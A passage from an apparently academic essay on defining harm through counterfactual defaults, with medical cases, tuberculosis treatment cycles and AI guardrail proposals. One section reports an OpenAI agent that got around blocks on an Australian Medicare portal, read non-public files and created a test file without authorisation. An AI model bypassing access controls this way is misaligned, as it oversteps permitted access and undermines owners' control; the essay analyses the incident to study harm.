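| Death without further pain | 0.3 | No |
| Living on in pain | 0.1 | No |

Someone who opposes euthanasia in every case may not accept these utilities. If living on in pain has a utility of 0.5 and is the default, euthanasia harms the patient by 0.2 even when nobody can control the pain. So two people who disagree about euthanasia may be disagreeing about how good the patient's life is, or about what palliative care can achieve, and changing d would not resolve that disagreement.

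The verdict also depends on the structure of the model. Suppose the model has a separate variable for whether the illness causes further pain. The patient died, so the illness caused none. If we hold that fact fixed and take away the injection, the patient is alive and comfortable. H2 then holds, and with a default of 0.8 the doctor harmed the patient but did not strictly harm him, just as the car harmed Bob by steering into the fence. Beckers and colleagues put everything that makes up the outcome into a single variable and do not let modellers change one part separately. That rule prevents this result if the pain counts as part of the outcome, but not if the modeller treats it as one of the outcome's causes.

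### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it was researching public spending on medicines and got around blocks that had denied it certain information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that it had accessed "both public and non-public files" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), though he described the portal's contents as non-sensitive.

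OpenAI later emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. In the email, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the company wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or deleted anything. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and the entry "unauthorised".

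Both descriptions could be right, which makes harm hard to establish. The table compares the entry with what would have happened if the agent had stopped when the portal blocked it, assuming OpenAI's account is accurate.

| Default | What the utility has to measure | Did the entry do harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' records stay private | Patients' privacy | No |
| The portal works and its data are intact | Quality of the service | No |
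| Staff do only their ordinary security work | Staff time and money | Yes, by the cost of responding |
| Nobody enters without permission | Control over the agency's own systems | Yes, by an amount that no record shows |

The default matters less here than the utility function. H2 requires the agency to be worse off than if the agent had stopped. If the utility function gives the same number to "someone entered and nothing was lost" as to "nobody entered", H2 fails and there is no harm under any default. A default based on rights doesn't help by itself. The Australian government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed an offence. Finding an offence would show that the agency was entitled to keep the agent out, but not that the agency was worse off. We would have to say either that the entry was wrong but not harmful, or that control over one's own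 systems is valuable in itself. The second option is plausible, but the evaluator then has to decide how valuable that control is.

The cost of responding is a more ordinary loss. The government began a forensic investigation, and a minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected platform. But the portal had a flaw that needed fixing anyway, and a more harmful intruder might have found it first. To show that the agency lost overall, someone would have to estimate how likely such an intrusion was.

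A default based on what usually happens would be particularly misleading. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists several Australian data breaches, including one in 2022 that exposed the health claims and personal data of around 9.7 million customers of the insurer Medibank. Services Australia did very well compared with organisations that suffered breaches like that.

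OpenAI's delay in telling the agency is judged separately from the entry. By Information Age's timeline, the company had documented the incident internally by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September, about twelve weeks after the entry. The flaw stayed open during that time. If nobody else used it, the delay probably did the agency little harm in hindsight, although the expected harm was above zero while the flaw was open.

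### Three tuberculosis treatments in a circle

The cases so far involve one act or a choice between two. With three options, some measures of harm cannot put the options in order. Sawant and Stensrud show this in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, using invented figures for patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that can later become active disease. They rank six outcomes from worst to best.

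| Outcome after a year | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death | 1/6 | | |
| 2. Tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics | | 1/2 | |
| 3. Tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics | | | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | | |
| 5. Cured, with side effects | | 1/2 | |
| 6. Cured, without side effects | | | 1/6 |

Under the criticised definition, a treatment harms a patient if she would have had a better outcome under the treatment it replaces. Trials give only bounds on the share of patients harmed. For example, strong antibiotics cure half of patients, all of whom are better off than with no treatment. The other half end up with resistant tuberculosis and are better off only if they would otherwise have died, which is true of at most one sixth of all patients. So between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients gain.

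| Change of treatment | Share who gain | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|
| From none to strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From strong to weak antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From weak antibiotics to none | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 |

A doctor who changes treatment whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment. This happens because the definition counts patients, not how much each one gains or loses, so escaping death counts the same as avoiding side effects.

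The result applies only to definitions that count the share of people harmed, and only when there are more than two possible outcomes. Sawant and Stensrud note that the problem does not arise with two outcomes, so it does not affect the earlier comparison of treatments 1 and 2, where patients only live or die. They cite Richens and colleagues as using the counterfactual notion of harm, but *Counterfactual harm* weighs each loss by its size. By its first theorem, expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility. If a doctor changes treatment only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, every change raises expected utility, so no series of changes can lead back to the first treatment. Harm aversion, which gives harm extra weight, allows fewer changes, so it cannot create a cycle either.

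Sawant and Stensrud do not test whether the counting definition could avoid the circle by using one fixed default for all three options, but their numbers are enough to work it out. The table uses each treatment in turn as the default action and shows the share of patients that each option harms.

| Default action | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics | Order, least harmful first |
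|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 2/3 to 5/6 | None, strong, weak |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 to 1/2 | Strong, weak, none |
| Weak antibiotics | 1/6 to 1/3 | 1/2 to 2/3 | 0 | Weak, none, strong |

A fixed default removes the cycle, since each option now has a single score. But the three rankings follow the same cycle from different starting points, each beginning with its own default, so the evaluator's choice of default determines which action ranks first.

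A default utility d also removes the circle. If each outcome's utility is its number in the list, from 1 to 6, we can rank the treatments by their average utility after lowering every utility above d to d.

| Default utility | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics | Least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.67 | 2.5 | 3 | Weak antibiotics |
| 4 (the patient's present state) | 3.5 | 3 | 3.17 | No treatment |
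| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.33 | No treatment and strong antibiotics tie |
| 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | All tie |

This ranking needs only the results for each treatment separately, so it doesn't require guessing how a patient would have done under a treatment she didn't get. The top-ranked option still depends on the default, and it switches between weak antibiotics and no treatment when the default crosses 3.5.

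Alastair Norcross suggested a similar circle. One early death seems a greater harm than five million headaches, the headaches seem a greater harm than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that risk seems a greater harm than one early death. Beckers and colleagues answer that Norcross uses two different risks, one from driving to a shop for headache medicine and the other from living with a poisonous gas. They argue that people tend to ignore the familiar risk and exaggerate the frightening one, so the judgments don't form a circle. This answer doesn't apply to the tuberculosis case, where the treatments and their probabilities stay the same.

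### Dropping the default

Sawant and Stensrud conclude that doctors should compare treatments by expected utility. They therefore side with Dawid and Senn in the debate over personalised medicine, against Mueller and Pearl, who want harm to count for more than benefit.

As Beckers and colleagues present the debate, Mueller and Pearl's rule agrees with Dawid and Senn's when λ, the extra weight on harm, is 0, because the rise in the recovery rate equals the probability of benefit minus the probability of harm. When λ is higher, Mueller and Pearl's rule depends on each probability separately, and a trial gives only bounds on them. Sarvet and Stensrud extend Dawid and Senn's rule to any number of treatments and outcomes, where it becomes maximising expected utility.

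This approach still uses a default. Sawant and Stensrud call a treatment harmful in the "interventionist" sense if its average utility is below that of the existing standard of care. But changing the standard of care raises or lowers every treatment's score by the same amount, so it never changes which treatment is best. In the choice between medication and surgery, surgery is better whenever p is below one half, whatever the patient's default.

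That is an advantage, but the choice of utilities can affect the verdict just as much as the choice of a default. Sawant and Stensrud themselves show this by giving the six tuberculosis outcomes three different sets of utilities, all of which keep the same order from worst to best.

| Utilities of outcomes 1 to 6 | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
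| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.17 | 6 | 5 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.67 | 5 | 5.83 |

The last two sets give opposite rankings, and utilities can be chosen to produce any order. Defenders of expected utility can answer that a default-based definition also needs utilities, so it requires one more disputed judgement, the choice of default. They can add that health economists have established ways of measuring utilities, such as quality-adjusted life years, and nobody has a comparable method for defaults.

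Defenders of Mueller and Pearl can reply that averages leave out what doctors care about, since treatments 1 and 2 have the same recovery rate but only treatment 2 kills anyone. Sarvet and Stensrud can partly answer this because they let utility depend on the treatment as well as the outcome, so a doctor could give a lower utility to death under a treatment known to kill. They also report that some notions of harm can be expressed in interventionist terms, though Mueller and Pearl thought this impossible.

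Beckers and colleagues object that adding up utilities across people would have the hospital take Billy's organs. They also point out that the debate is about harm to a single patient, whereas health policy affects whole groups.

I think the scan-reading case shows the limit of dropping defaults more plainly. The hospital should use the system if it goes by expected utility. But expected utility can't settle whether the system harmed a particular patient, which is what his family asks, because that depends on comparing what happened to him with some alternative. A court hearing the family's claim therefore needs a default, even though someone who only chooses between policies does not.

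### Reporting a verdict when people dispute the default

An evaluator who cannot decide on a default can still report the flip point. For the patient choosing between medication and surgery, the evaluator would report that medication is less harmful if her default is below 0.556 and surgery is less harmful if it is above. A doctor who thinks the default is 0.6 and a relative who thinks it is 1 could then see that they agree that surgery is less harmful. The flip point is only as certain as the other numbers used to calculate it. If the risk of death is between 5% and 20%, the flip point is between 0.526 and 0.625. When a dispute is about which alternatives were available, as with euthanasia, there may be no single number to report, and the evaluator would have to state the condition in words, such as "if the doctor could have controlled the pain".

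A stricter policy is to report only the verdicts that hold for every admissible default. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a company must decide whether its driverless cars will travel at the speed limit, with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash per trip, or at 80% of the limit, with half that chance. A quick safe trip has utility 1, a slower one 0.9 and a fatal crash −1,000,000. The slower car is less harmful for every default above the utility of a crash. But in the example most people prefer the faster car, even after hearing the figures. Beckers and colleagues explain this by supposing that people treat the tiny chance of a crash as zero. So people who disagree about how much weight small risks deserve may still dispute a verdict that holds for every default.

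This policy also gives whoever draws up the list of admissible defaults a lot of power. The system that missed the tumour harmed the patient at every default above 0, so a hospital that gets 0 onto the list prevents any verdict. A reasonable restriction would exclude any default so low that nothing could harm the person. This would remove death as the default for the patient with the tumour, but also for the five patients who need Billy's organs, and their low default was what protected Billy. An evaluator who adopts the restriction therefore needs another way to protect him.

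An interval does not work as a compromise between people who disagree about the default. Beckers and colleagues designed theirs to separate adequate outcomes from good ones, and it measures harm from its lower end. If people disagree about whether the patient's default is 0.5 or 1, and the evaluator enters the interval from 0.5 to 1, the calculation uses 0.5 and recommends medication, so the view that the default is 1 has no effect on the recommendation.

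It is better to calculate the difference in harm at each end of the disputed range. With p at 0.1, medication does 0.05 less expected harm than surgery if the default is 0.5, and 0.4 more if the default is 1. An evaluator who has to recommend one could use the minimax regret rule, which picks the option with the smaller maximum excess harm over the other. The rule favours surgery, because its excess is at most 0.05 and medication's is at most 0.4. But a patient who is content with her medication could fairly object that the 0.4 applies only if the default is 1, which she doesn't accept.

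## Whether an evaluator can set defaults without a full account of human values

Part of the appeal of a rule against harm is that it seems to let an evaluator stop an AI system from hurting people without first working out everything people value, just as a food inspector can close a kitchen without knowing which restaurant in town is best. The need to choose a default makes this harder, because the choice often depends on what people are entitled to expect or what others owe them. How much the evaluator has to know about human values depends on the question.

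### What each question about harm requires

Suppose a hospital's program plans treatment for broken legs. A patient can recover fully, walk with a limp or lose the leg, and all patients rank the outcomes in that order. The program makes two mistakes. Ann ends up with a limp when she could have recovered fully. Ben loses his leg when the best available treatment would have left him with a limp. The default is full recovery, with utility 1, and losing the leg has utility 0. The utility of a limp is harder to settle, so the table uses three values.

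| Utility of a limp | Does the program harm Ann? | Does it harm Ben? | Harm to Ann | Harm to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Yes | Yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | Yes | Yes | 0.1 | 0.9 |

We can stretch the utility scale however we like without changing the yes-or-no verdicts, provided that the default moves with it. This is because H1 (the outcome is below the default) and H2 (the act caused this outcome rather than a better one) depend only on whether one number is smaller than another. For instance, if we always set the default to the utility of a limp, Ann suffers no harm in any row and Ben suffers harm in every row. But if we fix the default at 0.5 while the utility of a limp moves from 0.2 to 0.9, the verdict on Ann changes.

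The amounts of harm depend on the distances between outcomes. The program does Ann four times as much harm as Ben in the first row and a ninth as much in the last. An evaluator who wants to know which mistake to fix first therefore has to know how bad a limp is, and a ranking of the outcomes doesn't contain that information.

Adding up harms to different people requires a fuller account of values. Beckers and colleagues note that a sum treats a harm of 1 to one person as equal to a harm of 1 to another. In their first paper, they scale utilities so that the best outcome is 1 and the worst is 0, which causes no problem when only one person is involved. If we did this separately for a man who might get wet and a woman who might drown, getting wet and drowning would each count as a harm of 1.

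| Question | What the evaluator has to supply about values |
|---|---|
| Did the act harm her, given a default utility? | Her ranking of the outcomes and one cut-off in it |
| Did it harm her, given a default action? | Her ranking, the default action and sometimes the causal paths that count |
| Did it harm her, given a normality ordering? | Her ranking and a ranking of situations by how normal they are |
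| How much did it harm her? | Utilities whose differences mean something |
| Is the harm worth the benefit to her? | The utilities, plus a rate of exchange such as λ |
| Which policy harms a population least? | A common scale, a default for each person, and any groups that deserve special protection |

An evaluator also has to decide how to weigh risks. Beckers and colleagues let the evaluator replace each probability with a weight, using a function w, because people don't treat a one-in-a-million chance as a millionth of a certainty. They discuss a proposal by Heidari and colleagues to give small probabilities extra weight, partly to handle cases in which expected harm is the same but people feel differently. Suppose one policy is certain to do one unit of harm to a chosen person, and another gives each of 1,000 people a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same harm. Both have an expected harm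 of 1, but if w(0.001) = 0.002 and certainty keeps its weight of 1, the first policy scores 1 and the second scores 2. A rule that minimises weighted harm then favours the first policy, although psychologists report that people find singling out a victim especially troubling. Beckers and colleagues conclude that a policymaker has to decide how far to follow the way people actually weigh risks.

### The sceptic's argument and the gap in it

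A sceptic can argue that defining harm saves the evaluator no work at all.

1. The verdict depends on the default. Robin's golf clubs and the waiter's tip share their equations and can share their utilities, so only the default separates them.
2. Choosing a default for such a pair takes a norm, such as a custom of tipping or a view about who owes what to whom.
3. Norms of this kind are values.
4. So the evaluator has to bring in human values before the definition gives a verdict.
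5. So the evaluator needs the full account of human values that the definition was meant to replace.

This differs from the circularity objection, which was about whether harm can explain why an act is wrong. The sceptic could grant that it can and still object to how much work it takes to find out whether harm occurred.

Step 2 is open to dispute because an evaluator might take the default from statistics, though somebody would still have to choose the reference class and the date. Beckers and colleagues give the sceptic some support, since they say that anyone who ascribes harm must justify both the utility function and the default.

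Step 5 does not follow from step 4, because an evaluator can need some values without needing all of them. With three outcomes, there are only two useful places to put the default, at a limp or at full recovery. A default at the worst outcome means that nothing is ever a harm, and one above the best outcome gives the same verdicts as one at the best. With n outcomes in strict order, there are n − 1 useful places. Two people who disagree about the default may still agree on most cases. Whether Ann's program harmed her depends on which of the two defaults we choose, but Ben's program harmed him either way.

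Ranking the outcomes can be the hard part. An outcome variable records everything that matters to the person, and ten features that are each present or absent already give 1,024 possible outcomes. Ranking them all requires weighing health against money, privacy and many other things. But to judge whether a particular act caused harm, an evaluator only has to place the actual outcome below the default and find one better outcome that the act prevented. An evaluator can often do that for a death or a broken leg without knowing how the person ranks the other outcomes.

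### When every option harms someone

Suppose a dispatch program has one ambulance and two callers, Ivo with a broken leg and Mara with a broken wrist. For both of them, prompt help has utility 1. Waiting has utility 0.6 for Ivo and 0.7 for Mara. If the default for each is prompt help, sending the ambulance to Ivo harms Mara, sending it to Mara harms Ivo, and sending it to nobody harms both. An evaluator that judges only whether an option is harmful, and vetoes every option that is, would reject all three.

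The rankings alone rule out sending the ambulance to nobody, because that leaves neither caller better off and one of them worse off. They don't determine whether it should go to Ivo or Mara. The harm is 0.4 if Ivo waits and 0.3 if Mara waits, so the ambulance should go to Ivo if a unit on Mara's scale matters as much as a unit on his. If a unit on hers matters more than 4/3 as much, it should go to Mara. Beckers and colleagues' protection for small groups doesn't help, because every choice harms somebody it might protect, and by their own account the evaluator then goes back to adding up individual harms.

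A different default can remove the conflict. Suppose the ambulance service promises help within two hours for a broken wrist, and Mara will get it within two hours even if Ivo goes first. If her default is what the service promises, its utility is 0.7 and she is at her default while she waits, so sending the ambulance to Ivo first harms nobody. The gap in the sceptic's argument is most useful when, as here, at least one option keeps everybody at or above their default. Everyday decisions often have such an option, since leaving people alone usually keeps them where they are, but emergencies and shortages often don't. In those cases the evaluator needs most of what the sceptic said it would need.

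### Borrowing a default

An evaluator can easily use the ambulance service's promise as a default because other people have already weighed the competing considerations. Clinical guidelines, building codes and contracts can serve the same purpose. When such sources differ, the default needn't be a single action, since Richens and colleagues allow it to be a random choice among actions. If 70% of doctors would give treatment 1 and 30% would leave the disease untreated, the default can be that mixture. With the earlier figures for the two treatments, the expected harm is then 0 for treatment 1, 0.142 for treatment 2 and 0.21 for withholding treatment.

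Professional standards have gaps, and the people who must follow them sometimes write them. In the case of the car that steered into the fence, law reformers in Britain had recommended that manufacturers, not drivers, be held responsible for crashes. According to Beckers and colleagues, the manufacturers turned this into a standard under which the driver need not watch the road and gets ten seconds' notice. A rule about who is responsible also doesn't settle whether Bob's default is to be unhurt.

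Taking defaults from the law raises a further problem, because the law often tests for harm separately from fault. Richens and colleagues point out that a negligence claim requires proof of significant harm. The claimant also has to show that the defendant fell short of the standard of care. If the standard of care sets the default action, the two tests are no longer separate, and the patient with the rare allergic reaction again counts as unharmed. An evaluator would do better to use the standard of care to decide who is at fault and to take the patient's default from another source.

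### Asking the people affected

An evaluator can look to the people affected for a default. Beckers and colleagues think a default of full health is reasonable for a patient who finds any departure from it unacceptable. A doctor could ask her which outcomes she would regard as falling short, without needing a complete set of her preferences. Sometimes a person's earlier decision supplies the default. Alice put $80 into the market, so an assistant that treats her investment as the default follows her decision and needs no theory of prudent saving. Richens and colleagues suggest that Alice may care more about losses her assistant causes, for example by overriding a bet that would have paid off, than about losses from the market or from her own choices.

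If an evaluator sets defaults by asking the people affected, the result depends heavily on how the question is worded. If it asks a patient what she would like best, every withheld favour counts as a harm. If it asks what she would put up with, a resigned patient gets a low default. Young children and unconscious patients can't answer, and two neighbours may give answers that no program can satisfy together.

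Consent is a separate matter from the default. A woman might agree to an operation knowing that it kills one patient in a hundred, and then die from it. If her consent lowered her default to death, the worst outcome she had accepted, the operation would not have harmed her, and neither would a surgeon who killed her through carelessness. It seems more accurate to keep her default at life, count her death as a harm, and treat her consent as a reason not to blame a careful surgeon.

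### Taking the strictest candidate

An evaluator who can't choose between several defaults might use whichever gives the most harm. Richens and colleagues mention that taking the maximum over all default actions would remove the dependence on the default, but they reject it for every example they consider. Over the three default actions compared earlier, the maximum harm is 0.4 for withholding treatment and 0.16 for each treatment. Ranking withholding treatment last seems right, but the two treatments come out equal even though one kills some of its patients and the other never does. Under this rule, a passer-by with no duty of care also harms a patient by leaving her untreated, because treating her is one of the default actions. In the Batman example, giving away the clubs is one too, which brings back the bare comparison that made defaults necessary.

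Among candidate default utilities, the highest is the strictest. If it equals the utility of the best possible outcome, minimising harm amounts to maximising expected utility, as in the choice between medication and surgery. The evaluator then needs the complete utility function.

A strict default may still be useful for raising alarms. A false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time if the case is sent to her and she can overrule it, but if the program blocks the action automatically, patients go without a good drug.

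### Reading the default from the world or from ratings

People also leave evidence of what they care about. If a robot enters a room and sees an unbroken vase in the middle of the floor, somebody must have been walking around it, so they probably want it whole. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that infers what people want from the state of their surroundings, given a model of how those surroundings change and how people act in them. In small simulated environments, the algorithm could work out which side effects to avoid without anyone listing them.

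This differs from using the starting state as the baseline, which would also protect uneaten sushi from a hungry diner. The algorithm can distinguish what people keep in place from what merely happens to be there. But the world also reflects what people couldn't change and what some people imposed on others. A well-kept plantation is evidence of the owner's wishes. To learn the slaves' default from it, an evaluator has to know that the slaves didn't arrange it freely, and the method was supposed to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary.

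Ratings are a more direct source of defaults. Richens and colleagues imagine an assistant that manages Alice's health and learns from feedback. Clinicians rate an action lower if it does worse than the standard treatment rules, so the default is implicit in their ratings and nobody has to write it down. The assistant looks safe and goes into wide use, but by the fourth theorem described earlier, some change in how treatments work will still lead it to choose needlessly harmful ones. Clinicians can repair this by revising their ratings after the change, but they are then supplying the default again.

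### Independent of values, safe and useful

Each of these approaches takes values from somewhere. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the vase algorithm, has doubted whether any method could avoid doing so. In discussions of impact penalties, which discourage an agent from changing its surroundings, he argued that it is hard for a penalty to be independent of human values, prevent catastrophic plans, and still leave the agent able to do something useful.

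For example, one drug might turn a dying patient into a healthy one, while another does the reverse. Both drugs change the same variable, but in opposite directions. A penalty that ignores which value is better must treat the drugs alike, so it either prevents both the cure and the poisoning or permits both. The problem with Robin and the waiter has the same form, except that there the utilities are known and the default is missing.

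But this isn't a proof, because real catastrophes often have structural features that ordinary good deeds lack. A drug that kills a patient removes all his options and one that cures him adds some, so a penalty on losing options would distinguish the drugs without any assumption that life is good. The side-effect penalties described earlier rely on regularities like this and fail where the regularities don't hold. Locking a violent man in a cell removes many of his options and may still be right, and a person can suffer severe pain without losing any options.

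The claim also leaves out that a penalty can depend on values to different degrees. The rule "keep everyone alive and uninjured if you can" depends on very few values, and hardly anyone rejects them. It would be safe in many settings and would leave an agent plenty of useful things to do. It falls short in the ambulance case, and when an agent's plans threaten people's savings or freedom rather than their bodies.

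### AI systems that predict harm

One proposal is to leave the judgement to an AI system with no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would build theories to explain observations and answer questions with probabilities. One use would be as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high. An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024), works on the mathematics. Because the true theory of the world is unknown, it derives limits on the risk of harm by searching for theories that are both plausible and pessimistic.

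The limits concern the probability of violating a given safety specification, so a default would have to be part of that specification. Even if the guardrail blocks anything with more than a 5% probability of harm and the system predicts the results of the two treatments perfectly, what it blocks still depends on how the specification defines the harmful event.

| Harmful event | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Options allowed |
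|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient dies | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | None |
| The patient dies but would have lived untreated | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | No treatment, treatment 1 |
| The patient dies but would have lived under another option | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.16 | None |

The first definition implicitly makes staying alive the default for everyone, however ill they are. In a hospice, it would block almost everything. The other two compare the patient's outcome with what would have happened otherwise, so the system has to answer counterfactual questions and someone has to decide which alternatives count.

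An AI without goals has no reason to pick a lenient default, as a company might, but it still needs a way to choose one. It could treat the right definition as one more unknown and estimate it from what people have written about harm. If it gave the second and third definitions equal probability, treatment 1 would score 0 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08. A drug that certainly kills 8% of patients who would have lived untreated could get the same score. A doctor would want to know whether the 8% reflects a risk of death or disagreement about the definition of harm, so the system should report the two separately. If the system instead searched for the most pessimistic definition, as the method does for theories, it would in effect adopt the strictest default, which blocks every option in this example.

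The guardrail would also need a workable test of causation. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether harm occurred under their definition is DP-complete, so the time required probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. They expect most practical models to be small enough for this to be manageable, but the models needed for an agent acting in the open world may not be. The obvious shortcut is the but-for test, which is much faster.

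Beckers and colleagues illustrate the danger with a military drone that must decide whether to bomb a camp. Two camps lie close together, one of refugees and one of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone mistakes the refugees for the rebels and bombs them. The refugees would have died anyway, so the bombing fails the but-for test. A guardrail built on that test would assign no harm to bombing the refugees, even with correct information about who was in the camp.

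### What an AI's behaviour reveals about harm

Someone who can't inspect an AI system might try to learn from its behaviour whether it expects to do harm. Bellot, Richens and Everitt studied this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025). They assume that the system acts as if it had a causal model of the world that gives correct probabilities for the results of each decision, and that an observer can record those results, including whether the affected person ends up well off (1) or not (0). The system's "belief" about harm is then the probability, in its model, that a decision leaves the person at 0 when a baseline decision would have left her at 1.

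Several different models can fit the same observations, so the observer can only narrow this probability to a range. Let E be the proportion of people who do well under the decision and E₀ the proportion who do well under the baseline. Their sixth theorem puts the harm between max{0, E + E₀ − 1} and min{E, E₀}. These limits can't be right. For treatment 1 compared with no treatment, they give a harm of between 0.3 and 0.5, although only 20% of patients die. They are in fact the limits on the probability that a person would do well under both decisions. The proof defines harm correctly, and from that definition the standard result gives a range from

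max{0, E₀ − E} to min{E₀, 1 − E}

| Decision | Baseline | Lowest possible harm | Highest possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | No treatment | 0 | 0.2 |
| Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| No treatment | Treatment 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With the corrected limits, the theorem's range for harm is never wider than 0.5, so it still gives an observer some information. The fifth theorem covers a related measure of fairness, based on whether a person would have done as well with a different race or sex. Its range is always 1 wide and always includes perfect fairness, so behaviour alone can never show that a system expects to be unfair. Behaviour can show that a system expects to cause harm, but only if its decision does worse on average than the baseline.

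The range also widens if the system has learned to pursue something slightly different from what the observer records, or if conditions change. The researchers show that if the system knows only that some part of the world has changed, and not how, its past behaviour does not rule out any preference between decisions.

The observer has to supply the baseline. If a system withholds treatment and the baseline is treatment 1, its model must imply that withholding treatment harms at least 30% of patients. If the baseline is no treatment, the harm is 0, whatever its model. The same records support both findings, and the observer can't tell from them which baseline the system used, or whether it used one.
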